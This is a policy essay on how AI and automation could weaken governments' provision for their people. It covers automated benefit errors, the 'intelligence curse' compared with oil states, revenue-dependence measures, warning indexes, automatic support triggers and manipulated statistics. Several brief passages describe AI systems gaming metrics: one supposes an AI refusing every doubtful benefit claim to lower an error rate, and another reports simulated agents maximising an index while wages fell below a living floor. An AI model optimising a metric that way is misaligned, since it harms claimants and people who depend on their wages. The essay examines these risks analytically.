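Software can change how many people a benefit reaches without any change in the law. In 2007 Indiana began replacing local caseworkers with call centres and automated processing run by a group of companies led by IBM. It introduced the system in some counties before others, which let Wu and Meyer (2023) compare them. After a year, food stamp enrolment was 15 per cent lower in the counties with the new system, and cash welfare enrolment was 24 per cent lower. A 15 per cent fall is large enough to cancel the usual rise in food stamp enrolment when unemployment increases by one percentage point. Indiana ended the contract in 2009.

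Automated systems can also repeat one mistake thousands of times. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS accused about 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. In Australia, a system that became known as Robodebt averaged people's yearly income across fortnights, so a student who worked only in the summer could appear to have been earning while she claimed benefits. The government eventually refunded or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts.

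These systems followed fairly simple rules, and modern AI should be better at reading a payslip or noticing an unusual case. Automation can also reach people who would never apply. For example, American schools give many children free meals automatically because their families already receive food stamps. But the effect depends heavily on what officials want the software to achieve. Each state's food stamp bill will depend on an error rate that doesn't count eligible people the state wrongly turned away, and CBPP (2025) notes that states face no comparable penalty for those mistakes. An AI system designed to lower that rate could do so by refusing every doubtful claim. Counting wrongful refusals in the rate would remove this incentive.

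Appeals offer some protection, but only if people know about a decision and can contest it in time. Many of those accused in Michigan missed the notices because the state sent them to online accounts they no longer checked. A low number of appeals therefore doesn't prove that decisions are good. Regulators would learn more by having people recheck a random sample of refusals, including cases where nobody complained.

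Appeals are starting to involve AI too. In 2024 Nevada arranged for a Google language model to draft rulings on unemployment appeals, with human referees approving them. This could shorten the wait for people with no income, but it could also leave referees with more drafts to approve than they can check. If the same kind of model both refused the claim and drafted the ruling, the appeal might repeat the original mistake.

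People can still correct automated errors quickly if they look for them. In 2023, federal officials found that about 30 states had been automatically renewing public health insurance by checking the eligibility of whole families instead of each person, so eligible children lost cover because a parent earned too much. After the officials intervened, states restored cover to nearly 500,000 people, most of them children.

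### Small shocks as tests

Researchers can measure how public provision responds to need only when need changes, so estimates from calm years are a poor guide to the next crisis. Waiting for a national recession would give almost no warning, but researchers can study the local shocks that happen every year, such as when a factory closes, a flood ruins a harvest or a large employer automates its office.

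One such event proves little because other things change in the same county. Suppose the normal rise in food stamps after a local shock is 15 per cent, and chance typically moves a single county's result by 20 percentage points. Averaging 100 similar counties with independent results reduces that uncertainty to about 2 points, so a fall in the average response from 15 to 8 per cent would be clear. In practice, researchers would need more than 100 counties, because those in the same state share rules and offices. Ganong and Liebman measured changes over three years, which is too slow for a warning. With monthly payment records, researchers could see within half a year how many laid-off workers had received help and how long they had waited.

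How a benefits system handles a small shock doesn't show how it would handle a large one. An unemployment office that pays 500 dismissed factory workers on time may still fail to do so when 50,000 people apply at once, as many offices did in 2020. Governments could test for this by running made-up claims through a copy of the system and counting how many it can process in a week.

Economists can also calculate the response before any shock by applying current tax and benefit rules to a survey of real households. Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2012) did this for a rise in unemployment and found that taxes and benefits would offset 47 per cent of the lost income in the European Union and 34 per cent in the United States. A change in the law alters such an estimate immediately, perhaps years before the next recession. But the estimate depends on assumptions about who claims benefits and how well benefit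 offices work, which the local tests would check.

A decline in the response to need would not show that AI was the cause, since Congress weakened food stamps in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. The test could still trigger a remedy. For example, if fewer than half of the eligible families in such counties received help within 30 days, a law could require the state to start paying after a short application and check the details later.

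## How far governments depend on their people for revenue and work

A government's record of helping people in hardship doesn't show why it helped them. If its leaders acted partly because they needed people's taxes and work, AI could remove that reason long before any benefit rule changed. Figures on government revenue and staffing might show this happening.

### The intelligence curse

Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers. The argument is that if AI could bring in the revenue and do this work instead, governments would provide less for their people unless something else sustained that support.

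*Gradual Disempowerment* notes that even tax collection relies on most people complying voluntarily, and that police and soldiers can refuse orders. It also traces mass schooling to the state's need for skilled workers and motivated recruits. But Agustina Paglayan, whose research the paper cites, found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach obedience. Governments may therefore provide services because they fear their people as well as because they need them.

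*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay by Luke Drago that he and Rudolf Laine expanded into a series in 2025, compares AI with oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse than more diverse economies at raising ordinary people's living standards, which economists call the "resource curse". Many of these countries are rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from the resource. Such a government gains little revenue from educating its people, so it has less reason to do so. Drago expects AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it could do nearly all the work and would not run out. An oil state still needs some workers, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out or the world stops buying it.

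Drago thinks there is a more than 90 per cent chance that AI will be able to outperform people at most valuable work within 20 years. Drago also thinks the outcome would be settled one to five years after such AI became widely available, but no calculation supports that estimate. The comparison with oil states is easier to check, because many countries have depended on oil revenue for decades.

### Would AI replace the lost taxes?

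Automation could leave a government short of money rather than independent of its people. Suppose it taxes wages at 40 per cent and profits at 25 per cent. If 10 per cent of national income moves from wages to profits, its revenue falls by 1.5 per cent of national income.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate the effect with a model of the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and output grows by 12 per cent. But if public services expand with demand, the deficit before interest payments rises by nearly 1 per cent of output, mostly because profits are taxed less than wages. If the government holds services at their old level, the deficit falls by 1.5 per cent of output. When foreigners own the machines, public finances can worsen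 even if services don't grow, because much of the income escapes domestic taxes.

In the model, everyone who loses a task finds other work, so it leaves out the cost of supporting unemployed people. Even so, the model weakens the comparison with oil. Governments would need new taxes to fund themselves from AI income, and a country without large AI companies might struggle to collect them. At first, most governments would probably need wage taxes as much as ever while collecting relatively less from them.

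*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to help people. The tax would pay for benefits, but it would also give governments income that doesn't depend on wage earners, the kind Drago worries about. The law would therefore have to commit the money to households.

### Oil, taxes and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated

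$$D_{i,t} = a + b_1\,\text{Oil}_{i,t-5} + b_2\,\text{Minerals}_{i,t-5} + b_3\,D_{i,t-5} + \text{controls}$$

where $D_{i,t}$ is the score of country $i$ in year $t$, and oil and minerals are exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. The controls include income and religion. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports went with a fall of 0.49 points over five years. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose 1.5 points. The effect was much smaller in richer countries. For a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year, the model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per head was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

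Ross also tested whether taxes explain the link between oil and democracy. When a government raised 10 percentage points more of its revenue from personal, corporate and sales taxes, its democracy score was about 0.2 points higher. Accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent, so they explain only a small part of it. The tax effect also faded within two or three years. Because the measure combines corporate taxes with taxes on wages, the result can't show whether a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would behave like an oil state.

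A more basic objection is that oil states may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. When Ross allowed for lasting differences between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) focused on this problem, following countries over time with data going back to 1800. Across 163 countries, more oil income went with more democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight fitted the pattern of a resource curse, while 19 showed the opposite pattern and 26 showed no clear pattern.

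Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion for recent decades. Oil states had become more democratic since the 1970s, but other countries had done so much faster, which is missed when oil states are studied alone. Oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but after 1980 the rate for other countries was more than twice that for oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s, because foreign companies had previously taken most of the profits. One study they cite put governments' share of oil profits at 50 per cent in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974.

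The size of oil income's effect depends heavily on when the change is assumed to have happened. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the assumed year is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984.

Later work hasn't settled the dispute. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, used better data on government revenue and found a large effect, while O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect. The best-supported claim is the narrower one Ross (2013) makes in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Andersen and Ross report that other studies found no average effect on countries that are already democratic. The record of oil states is therefore a poor basis for predicting that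 an established democracy would stop responding to its people once AI supplied its revenue.

### Provision without influence

Measures of democracy don't show whether people have food, water and medicine. The evidence on whether they do is even harder to reconcile with a simple resource curse. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* claims that most people in rentier states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Oman.

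Drago himself quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two governments that had about the same freedom from taxpayers but treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was under an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to only 109, and most people remained very poor.

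Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power during an armed rebellion and built clinics and schools partly to win people over. Saudi Arabia's king responded similarly in 2011, announcing about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits as protests spread across the Arab world. Fear of revolt can therefore lead rulers to provide for their people even when they don't need their taxes. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can withdraw such concessions later, and that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make revolt much less threatening.

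The Gulf states also show that being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen. Foreign workers do most of the work but get far fewer benefits than citizens, who in Qatar receive free electricity and water. Each foreign worker is easy to replace, so the state's need for foreign labour gives an individual worker little power.

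Citizens of these states live comfortably but have little say in government, which is close to relative disempowerment. Their living standards can be secure for decades, but they have few ways to defend them. In May 2020, after oil prices collapsed, Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop a cost-of-living allowance for public employees from June and triple its sales tax from July. Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament in May 2024, and the government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of citizenship, on which most state benefits depend. The government promised many of them that they would keep their benefits, but there is no parliament to hold it to that promise.

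Norway is rich in oil, and its people still have political influence. It had been an independent democracy for more than 60 years when it found oil in 1969, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per resident. But a spending rule limits how much the government takes from the fund, and taxes on ordinary economic activity still pay for most public services, so Norway is an imperfect test of what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers.

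### Calculating revenue dependence

One indicator of a government's financial dependence on its people is the share of revenue that comes from wages and household spending:

$$F = \frac{T_w + T_c}{T}$$

$T_w$ is revenue from taxes on wages, including payroll taxes, $T_c$ is revenue from taxes on what households buy, and $T$ is total revenue. The table applies this to the US federal government, using rounded Treasury figures for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The Treasury doesn't split income tax revenue by type of income, so the calculation assumes two-thirds of it comes from wages, which is roughly wages' share of the income reported on American tax returns.

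| Source | Billions of dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll taxes | 1,750 | 33% |
| Income tax on wages | 1,770 | 34% |
| Income tax on other income | 890 | 17% |
| Corporate income tax | 450 | 9% |
| Customs and excise duties | 300 | 6% |
| Other | 70 | 1% |
| Total | 5,230 | 100% |

If households ultimately pay all the customs and excise duties, $F$ is about 73 per cent. It falls to 70 per cent if wages account for 60 per cent of income tax, and rises to 77 per cent if they account for 75 per cent. State governments rely more on sales taxes, so household spending would make up a larger share if the calculation covered all levels of government. The federal government also borrowed about $1.8 trillion that year, so wages and household spending financed only a little over half of what it spent.

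Corporate tax is hard to classify because some of it also depends on people. A supermarket pays it out of profits from selling food to households, and economists think that workers bear part of the tax through lower pay. An AI company that sells to other companies depends on households much less directly. $F$ can also fall when people have lost nothing. If corporate tax revenue doubled and nothing else changed, $F$ would drop from 73 to 67 per cent, even though workers paid as much as before. Analysts therefore need to track wage taxes in dollars, adjusted for inflation, as well as their share of total revenue.

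Capital gains, the profits people make by selling shares or other property, cause a different problem. They belong to people, but mostly to rich people, and they rise and fall with the stock market. An AI boom can also inflate the wage figure. When a chip company pays an engineer in shares, American law taxes the shares as wages, so tax from a few thousand very well-paid employees could hide a fall in the tax everyone else pays. A government can therefore rely heavily on taxing wages even if most wage earners provide very little of that revenue. The richest 1 per cent of taxpayers already pay about 40 per cent of federal income tax.

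Taxes on household spending can be misleading for another reason. If a government pays someone a basic income of 1,000 and collects 150 of it through sales tax, the 150 counts as revenue from household spending, even though the government has only recovered some of its own money. In a country where most people lived on benefits, $F$ would have to exclude this revenue to measure the government's dependence on its people at all.

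A second useful figure is the share of government revenue that comes from a few AI and computing companies. Accounting rules now require American public companies to report their federal income tax payments separately from state and foreign ones, so researchers can add up the payments from annual reports.

Ireland relies heavily on a few companies for tax revenue but has kept its pensions and benefits. Corporation tax raised about 27 per cent of its tax revenue in 2022, and ten companies, mostly foreign-owned, paid 57 per cent of that, or about 15 per cent of all tax revenue. The government has begun saving some of the money, partly because it worries that the companies might leave. Depending on a few companies may give them influence over policy, but the government still has a reason to keep its other taxpayers.

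### Officials and soldiers

Staff numbers measure how much a government depends on people's work. In 1989 East Germany, a country of 16 million people, had about 91,000 full-time secret police employees, or one for every 180 residents, and some 180,000 informants. That October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled thousands of armed men but did not order them to fire, and some members of the workers' militia had refused to report for duty. Software that can monitor cameras and read messages could do much of the informants' work, and armed drones would make a government less dependent on people's willingness to report for duty.

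When a government needs thousands of soldiers to carry out an order, they can refuse, but this is an unreliable safeguard because many may still obey. In June 1989, Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing, although at least one general had refused to lead his men there.

The figure to measure is how many people a government needs to collect taxes, pay benefits and use force, not how many it employs. The US tax agency lost about a quarter of its staff in early 2025 because the administration cut the workforce, not because AI had taken over their work. Counting employees would have suggested that the government depended much less on its staff, although the agency might only have become worse at collecting taxes. Analysts could learn more by asking how much of each function would continue if most of the remaining staff refused to work. Tax and benefit offices could estimate this from records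 of strikes and shutdowns. The loss of dependence would be most dangerous in armies and intelligence agencies, but they keep such information secret, so the indicator is weakest for them.

### Whether votes can replace economic need

The main reply to Drago is that people can get a government to provide for them through votes, law and shared ideas of fairness, even if it doesn't need their money. Some good evidence supports this. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), Thomas Fujiwara studied what happened when Brazil introduced electronic voting machines. Many poorly educated people had spoiled their paper ballots by mistake, and the machines made their votes count. State governments then shifted spending towards health care, and fewer poorly educated mothers had underweight babies. Grant Miller (2008) found that when American states gave women the vote,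 local spending on public health rose sharply and child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent. In both cases, governments provided more even though the new voters hadn't suddenly become more valuable as workers or taxpayers.

These studies show that political influence can improve provision by itself, but not that votes would still constrain governments that no longer needed people at all. Elections constrain leaders partly because officials count the votes honestly, judges enforce the result and soldiers won't help a loser stay in office. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI could take over much of this work, including the drafting and interpretation of laws.

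Drago and Laine accept much of the reply. They credit Norway's institutions for its success and think that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse. The disagreement is mainly about how long democratic institutions would last after people lost their economic importance, which no country has tested.

### A warning or only a motive?

Revenue figures are quick and reliable. The US Treasury publishes its receipts within two weeks of the end of each month and rarely revises them much. But Drago's proposed sign of danger, a revenue breakdown that looks more like an oil state's than a typical rich country's, would have given a false alarm in 1952. Corporate tax supplied about 32 per cent of US federal revenue that year, a slightly larger share than Norway has recently received from oil, and payroll taxes supplied only about 10 per cent. Yet provision for old and poor Americans grew enormously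 over the following decades. Judging by its revenue breakdown, the federal government depends more on wages now than it did in 1952, even though labour's share of income has fallen.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show the same weakness. Both governments depended little on taxpayers, but Oman provided for its people very well and Equatorial Guinea very badly, so no one could have told them apart from revenue figures alone. Those figures show how much a government would lose by neglecting its people. How its leaders respond to that depends on elections, courts and their fear of revolt.

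A fall in dependence could still serve as an early prompt to act, because people can bargain best while the government needs them. A legislature could commit now to a review if inflation-adjusted revenue from wage taxes falls for three years in a row while total revenue grows. A boom in company profits alone would not trigger the review, but a deliberate cut in wage taxes could. Reviewers could consider whether to move essential benefits from yearly budgets into standing law, and whether any plan to automate the police or army would leave enough people able to refuse an unlawful order.

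## Reading the indicators together

A fall in wage-tax revenue would show that a government depends less on its people, but it wouldn't show whether they can still buy food. Other measures can show that, but each misses something, so a warning system has to compare several.

### Four paths

A hypothetical family earns 2,200 a month and receives 200 in benefits. Its necessities cost 2,000, and it has 3,000 in savings. The table shows the family's finances at the start and along four paths that AI might set them on.

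| | Wages | Benefits | Cost of necessities | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,200 | 200 | 2,000 | 1.20 |
| Benefits replace lost wages | 800 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1.20 |
| The government then halves the benefits | 800 | 800 | 2,000 | 0.80 |
| Incomes hold but necessities become dear | 2,200 | 200 | 2,500 | 0.96 |
| Incomes and prices hold but the waterworks fails | 2,200 | 200 | 2,000 | 1.20 |

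The coverage ratio is 1.20 in three of the five rows, but in one of those three the family lives mainly on benefits, and in another the family has no water.

When benefits replace wages, hiring of beginners would probably fall first, because employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. The labour share would fall next, followed by revenue from wage taxes, and spending on benefits would rise. The coverage ratio and the household income share would stay level, so anyone watching only those would miss the change. The family still has what it needs and may always have it, but its wages no longer cover its necessities, and its savings would last only two and a half months if the benefits stopped.

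When the government cuts the benefits, the earliest sign is the bill or budget. Refusals and waiting times may then rise, and the number of recipients falls. The family's coverage ratio drops in the month its payment shrinks, and its savings run out seven and a half months later. Unpaid bills and missed meals follow. The labour share would not show any of this, because wages fell earlier and need not fall again.

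If necessities become more expensive, prices in auctions and long-term contracts should rise before prices in shops. The hours of work needed to buy a basket of necessities would then rise, and the coverage ratio would fall. The household income share would not reflect this because it doesn't account for prices. This family is short by 100 a month. Its savings could cover the gap for two and a half years, but a neighbour with no savings would fall behind on the rent in the first month.

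Before a supply system fails, the number of trainees may fall, then the number of qualified staff, and then the plant's drill results may worsen. Spare capacity may also shrink. The coverage ratio would not reflect these changes, because if the water supply failed, a family with twice the income would have no water either.

Nobody has seen an AI-driven economy follow any of these paths, so the sequences are expectations. The lead times in the next table are rough judgements based mostly on American cases.

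| Path | Earliest useful indicator | Indicator that misses it | Lead time | Publication delay | Main false alarm | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits replace wages | Labour share, if productivity explains the fall | Coverage ratio | Probably years | Five weeks | Prices that rise faster than pay | Put benefits into standing law and build up savings |
| Benefits shrink | A bill or budget that cuts them | Labour share | Three weeks to two years | None | A bill that never passes | Emergency payments and food aid |
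| Necessities become dear | Auction and contract prices | Household income share | Up to two years for electricity, often weeks for food | Days for auctions, under a month for shop prices | A brief rise after a storm or war | Raise benefits in line with necessities |
| A supply fails | Number of staff who have passed a drill | Coverage ratio | Years for staffing, perhaps a day once only stored water is left | No regular publication | Retirements at a plant that needs fewer people | Train a crew and fill the stores |

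For benefits, advance notice has ranged from three weeks for food stamp recipients in October 2025 to more than two years for states preparing for their new charges.

Reading two indicators together can also distinguish paths that look alike on one of them. A falling labour share with a steady coverage ratio suggests that benefits or property income are replacing wages, so the next step is to check who can stop those payments. If the coverage ratio is falling too, families need help now.

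### Dashboards and composite indexes

Several projects already collect or combine measures of AI's effects. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes an index meant to warn regulators that growth is no longer reaching most people. It starts with GDP per person, $y$, and multiplies it by one minus the Gini coefficient, $G$, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). It then divides by consumer prices, $\pi$, and sets the result for 2010 at 1:

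$$\text{GAGI}_t = \frac{(1-G_t)\,y_t/\pi_t}{(1-G_{2010})\,y_{2010}/\pi_{2010}}$$

The formula has no weights to choose, and multiplying average income by $1-G$ is a respected method that Amartya Sen proposed in 1976. But dividing by prices is a serious flaw, because $y$ is already adjusted for inflation. Kandasamy argues that this isn't double counting, because the two adjustments cover different goods, but acknowledges not having tried the alternative.

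Suppose that real GDP per person grows by 20 per cent over 14 years, inequality doesn't change, and all prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year. People can buy 20 per cent more than before, but prices are 41 per cent higher, so the index falls to 0.85, the level Kandasamy uses to illustrate a danger threshold. The rise in American inequality that Kandasamy reports, from a Gini of 0.400 to 0.418, lowers the index by only 3 per cent. The paper's main finding, a widening gap between GDP and the index in the G7 countries, therefore probably reflects ordinary inflation more than inequality.

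Kandasamy calls the 0.85 threshold "purely indicative" and has not tested whether a fall in the index comes before harm. A projection in the paper reaches 0.85 by the early 2030s if policy doesn't change, but it assumes 3 per cent annual inflation, which alone would lower the index by almost 3 per cent a year. A corrected index could be tested on past collapses in living standards, such as Argentina's in 2001, to see whether it fell first. It would also have to avoid false alarms in countries where living standards did not collapse.

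Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, multiplies three scores:

- **Agency** depends on what happens to the hours that automation frees, the share of people in work, and whether wages reach a living-wage floor.
- **Wellbeing** depends on time for family and rest.
- **Economic stability** depends on output per person, inequality and, again, the share of people in work.

The three scores have equal weight, but employment counts twice because it enters two of them. None of them measures the price or supply of food, water or energy.

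The index multiplies its scores, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Above zero, though, a high score can still make up for a low one. Kandasamy trained software agents to maximise the total in a simulation of the US economy. Wellbeing rose to between 2.0 and 2.4 because automation freed people's time, while agency fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 as wages dropped below the living-wage floor. The total still rose to between 1.4 and 1.7, well above the 1.0 that Kandasamy treats as the minimum, even though workers could no longer live on their pay.

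Kandasamy concludes that governments should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score. The simulation is useful for showing how people could game such an index, but it doesn't show that the index would predict harm in a real economy, because it runs on the index's own equations.

In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) track AI investment, firms' use of AI, industrial robots, data centre electricity and projected changes in jobs. They keep these figures separate and unweighted, arguing that a single index "could hide this heterogeneity". They describe how far the economy has changed but don't test whether their figures predict harm. The data they list for others to collect are closer to what a warning system needs. These include the share of AI-assisted decisions that a person reviews, and how often staff override the software or someone reverses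 an automated decision.

The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers metrics of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, alongside recent news. Its introduction does not mention weighting the metrics or testing whether they predict later harm.

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that measures of how widely people use AI usually don't distinguish uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may be getting more done than ever, or may be about to lose her job. The post suggests interviewing the people involved, which would help but would be too slow for a monthly warning. For material security, it would be quicker to compare figures on AI use with figures on what people can afford.

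### Averages and weakest components

Suppose that statisticians score a country from 0 to 1 on how well it meets people's needs in four areas: income, prices, public support and physical supply. The first three score 0.9, but supply scores 0.1 because most taps are dry. The average is

$$\frac{0.9+0.9+0.9+0.1}{4} = 0.7$$

A second country that scores 0.7 in every area has the same average, although its people have water. Other ways of combining the scores separate the two countries more clearly:

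| Rule | Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 | Four scores of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Weakest component | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together. Uneven scores lower it more than they lower the arithmetic average, but 0.52 still looks like a moderate problem. The arithmetic average can even improve during a disaster. If supply falls further to 0.05 while the other three scores rise to 0.95, the average rises from 0.70 to 0.725.

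Reporting the weakest component makes sense for necessities because one can't replace another. A rent allowance doesn't help a family that has no water. The same rule should apply to groups of people, since an average across occupations would have hidden the destitution of Bengal's fishermen.

The rule produces more false alarms as components are added. If each of four components has a 5 per cent chance of a false low reading, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is falsely low is about 19 per cent. With twelve components it is 46 per cent. The famine standard instead requires all of its measures to pass their thresholds, which prevents most false alarms but delays the warning. A sensible compromise is to let a single low score start an inspection and to require a second source before spending a lot of money.

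Missing data can hide a shortage. If supply scores 0.1 and every other area scores at least 0.9, the lowest published score rises to 0.9 when the agency that measures supply stops publishing. Statisticians should therefore not publish an overall result while a score is missing. They also have to define a score of 1 in each area, and the best definition is that people have enough. If 1 meant "as good as in 2010", a country where people were hungry in 2010 would score 1 as long as hunger had not worsened.

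### Support that starts automatically

A warning leads to a faster response if a law already specifies what happens next. The best-known trigger for such a response is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm designed in 2019 to start payments to households early in a recession. The rule signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year. In records going back to 1970, it identified American recessions within a few months of their start, with almost no false alarms.

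The Sahm rule, which uses rising unemployment to identify recessions, signalled one in August 2024, after unemployment rose to 4.3 per cent. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that several Democratic bills would have started large stimulus payments immediately had they been law (AEI 2024). But the economy kept growing. Part of the rise in unemployment came from people joining the workforce, many of them immigrants, rather than losing jobs.

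Simulations of American unemployment benefits show a similar trade-off. Triggers that act at the start of a recession also extend benefits in healthier job markets than those in which Congress has historically extended them. The extensions that Congress improvised after the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions compare well with the common proposals for automatic ones. But those proposals would have cost almost nothing extra, so the main argument for them is that Congress may not always act.

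AI could harm workers in ways that the Sahm rule would miss. If unemployment rose by 0.4 percentage points every year, it would go from 4 to 8 per cent in a decade without triggering the rule. The unemployment rate also excludes people who have given up looking for work. Suppose a workforce of 100 has 4 unemployed people, and 3 of the others lose their jobs and stop looking. The rate barely rises, to 4 out of 97, or 4.1 per cent, although employment has fallen by about 3 per cent.

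A fixed threshold would detect the slow rise. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) describes Senator Brian Schatz's plan for an automatic government response once unemployment has exceeded 5.5 per cent for two quarters. In the slow-rise example, unemployment would pass that level late in the fourth year. A trigger based on benefit claims would be worse because it could miss job losses. Claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

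Other proposals differ in what they would trigger. Office of Senator Bennet's *Reforming Unemployment Insurance to Automatically Respond to Deteriorating Economic Conditions* (2024) is one of a set of plans covering unemployment insurance, direct payments, food aid and relief for state budgets. State relief has become more important now that many states will have to pay part of the cost of food stamps. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would also raise the money. Large AI companies would pay the greater of 2 per cent of the value of their tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services and some related transactions. Those rates would apply while unemployment is at or below 5 per cent and increase as unemployment rises above that level.

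People disagree about whether a trigger for support should require AI to be the cause. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that help for particular industries would repeat the restrictive rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for general support for any economic shock, since nobody knows which workers AI will affect.

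General support is the better choice for keeping people fed, because it doesn't have to wait for economists to establish the cause.

Unemployment is also only a proxy for material hardship. It would not rise if rents doubled or a waterworks failed. A government could therefore add a second trigger for payments, such as a 10% rise within a year in the hours of low-paid work needed to buy a basket of necessities. The wage and price data for this already come out within weeks. Nobody has tested such a rule, but economists could apply it to data from past decades and count how often it would have started payments when people did not need them.

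### When officials manage the number

Once an indicator can embarrass a government or cost it money, officials have a reason to influence it. In January 2007, Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index. Alberto Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, collected prices from a large Argentine supermarket's website and found inflation nearly three times the official rate. The same method produced inflation rates close to the official ones in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, so it probably did not cause the gap. Argentina's government fined private economists who published higher estimates than its own.

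The false prices also made poverty look lower, because they understated the cost of a basket of necessities. The official poverty rate fell to 4.7 per cent in 2013, and the government then stopped publishing it. A new government reported a rate of 32.2 per cent in 2016. A recession and a revised method explain some of the difference, but much of the poverty already existed when the official rate was low.

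Officials can also make an indicator look better without falsifying anything. Suppose a family's income is 1,800 and the official basket of necessities costs 2,000, so the family's coverage ratio is 0.9. If the statistics office puts a cheaper diet and a smaller flat in the basket, lowering its cost to 1,650, the ratio rises to 1.09 even though the family can't buy any more than before. The law should therefore fix the basket in advance, and for several years after any change the office should publish results for the old basket alongside the new.

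Incentives can also distort what companies report. Kandasamy cites counts by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which American employers attributed 4,247 announced job cuts to AI in 2023 and 54,836 in 2025. These counts rely on the reasons employers choose to give. At present, a company may cite AI because it sounds modern to investors. If a tax depended on the count, the same company could call the cuts a reorganisation.

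Incentives can also lead governments to overstate a figure. A state that receives federal money once its unemployment passes 5.5 per cent gains by reporting 5.6. If payments rise gradually with unemployment instead, governments have less reason to overstate or understate it, because a tenth of a point changes the payment only slightly. Independent sources make manipulation easier to detect, as supermarket prices did in Argentina, but detection doesn't necessarily stop it. Argentina's government kept publishing false figures for years after others had exposed them.

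### Who could still act

Every action in the table of paths needs somebody with the authority, money and staff to carry it out. If AI weakens voting and consumer choice, as *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, the people who receive the last and clearest warnings may have the least power to respond. Sahoo expects governments to rush relief to sectors that visibly collapse while neglecting the slow loss of people's economic role. Sahoo's account is speculative, but donors responded similarly to the famine in Somalia.

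Automatic triggers partly solve this problem, because legislators can pass them while they still depend on voters and workers. But a trigger is an ordinary law that a later legislature can repeal or refuse to fund, just as Alaska's politicians pay a smaller dividend than the state's formula prescribes. A trigger is harder to abandon if the law provides the money in advance, names the office that must pay, and lets people sue if they aren't paid.

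It also helps if several bodies can act independently, as judges and some states did when food stamps stopped in November 2025. A town can train a crew for its own waterworks without a national law, but few towns could replace lost wages for long. Local action therefore protects better against supply failures than against a lasting loss of income.

Overseers who have the power to act may correctly identify a failure and still respond slowly or not at all, for example because they fear liability, as a comment under the forum post on measuring disempowerment points out. Governments could test for this by triggering the payment system in one county each year without warning and timing how long the first payment takes to arrive.
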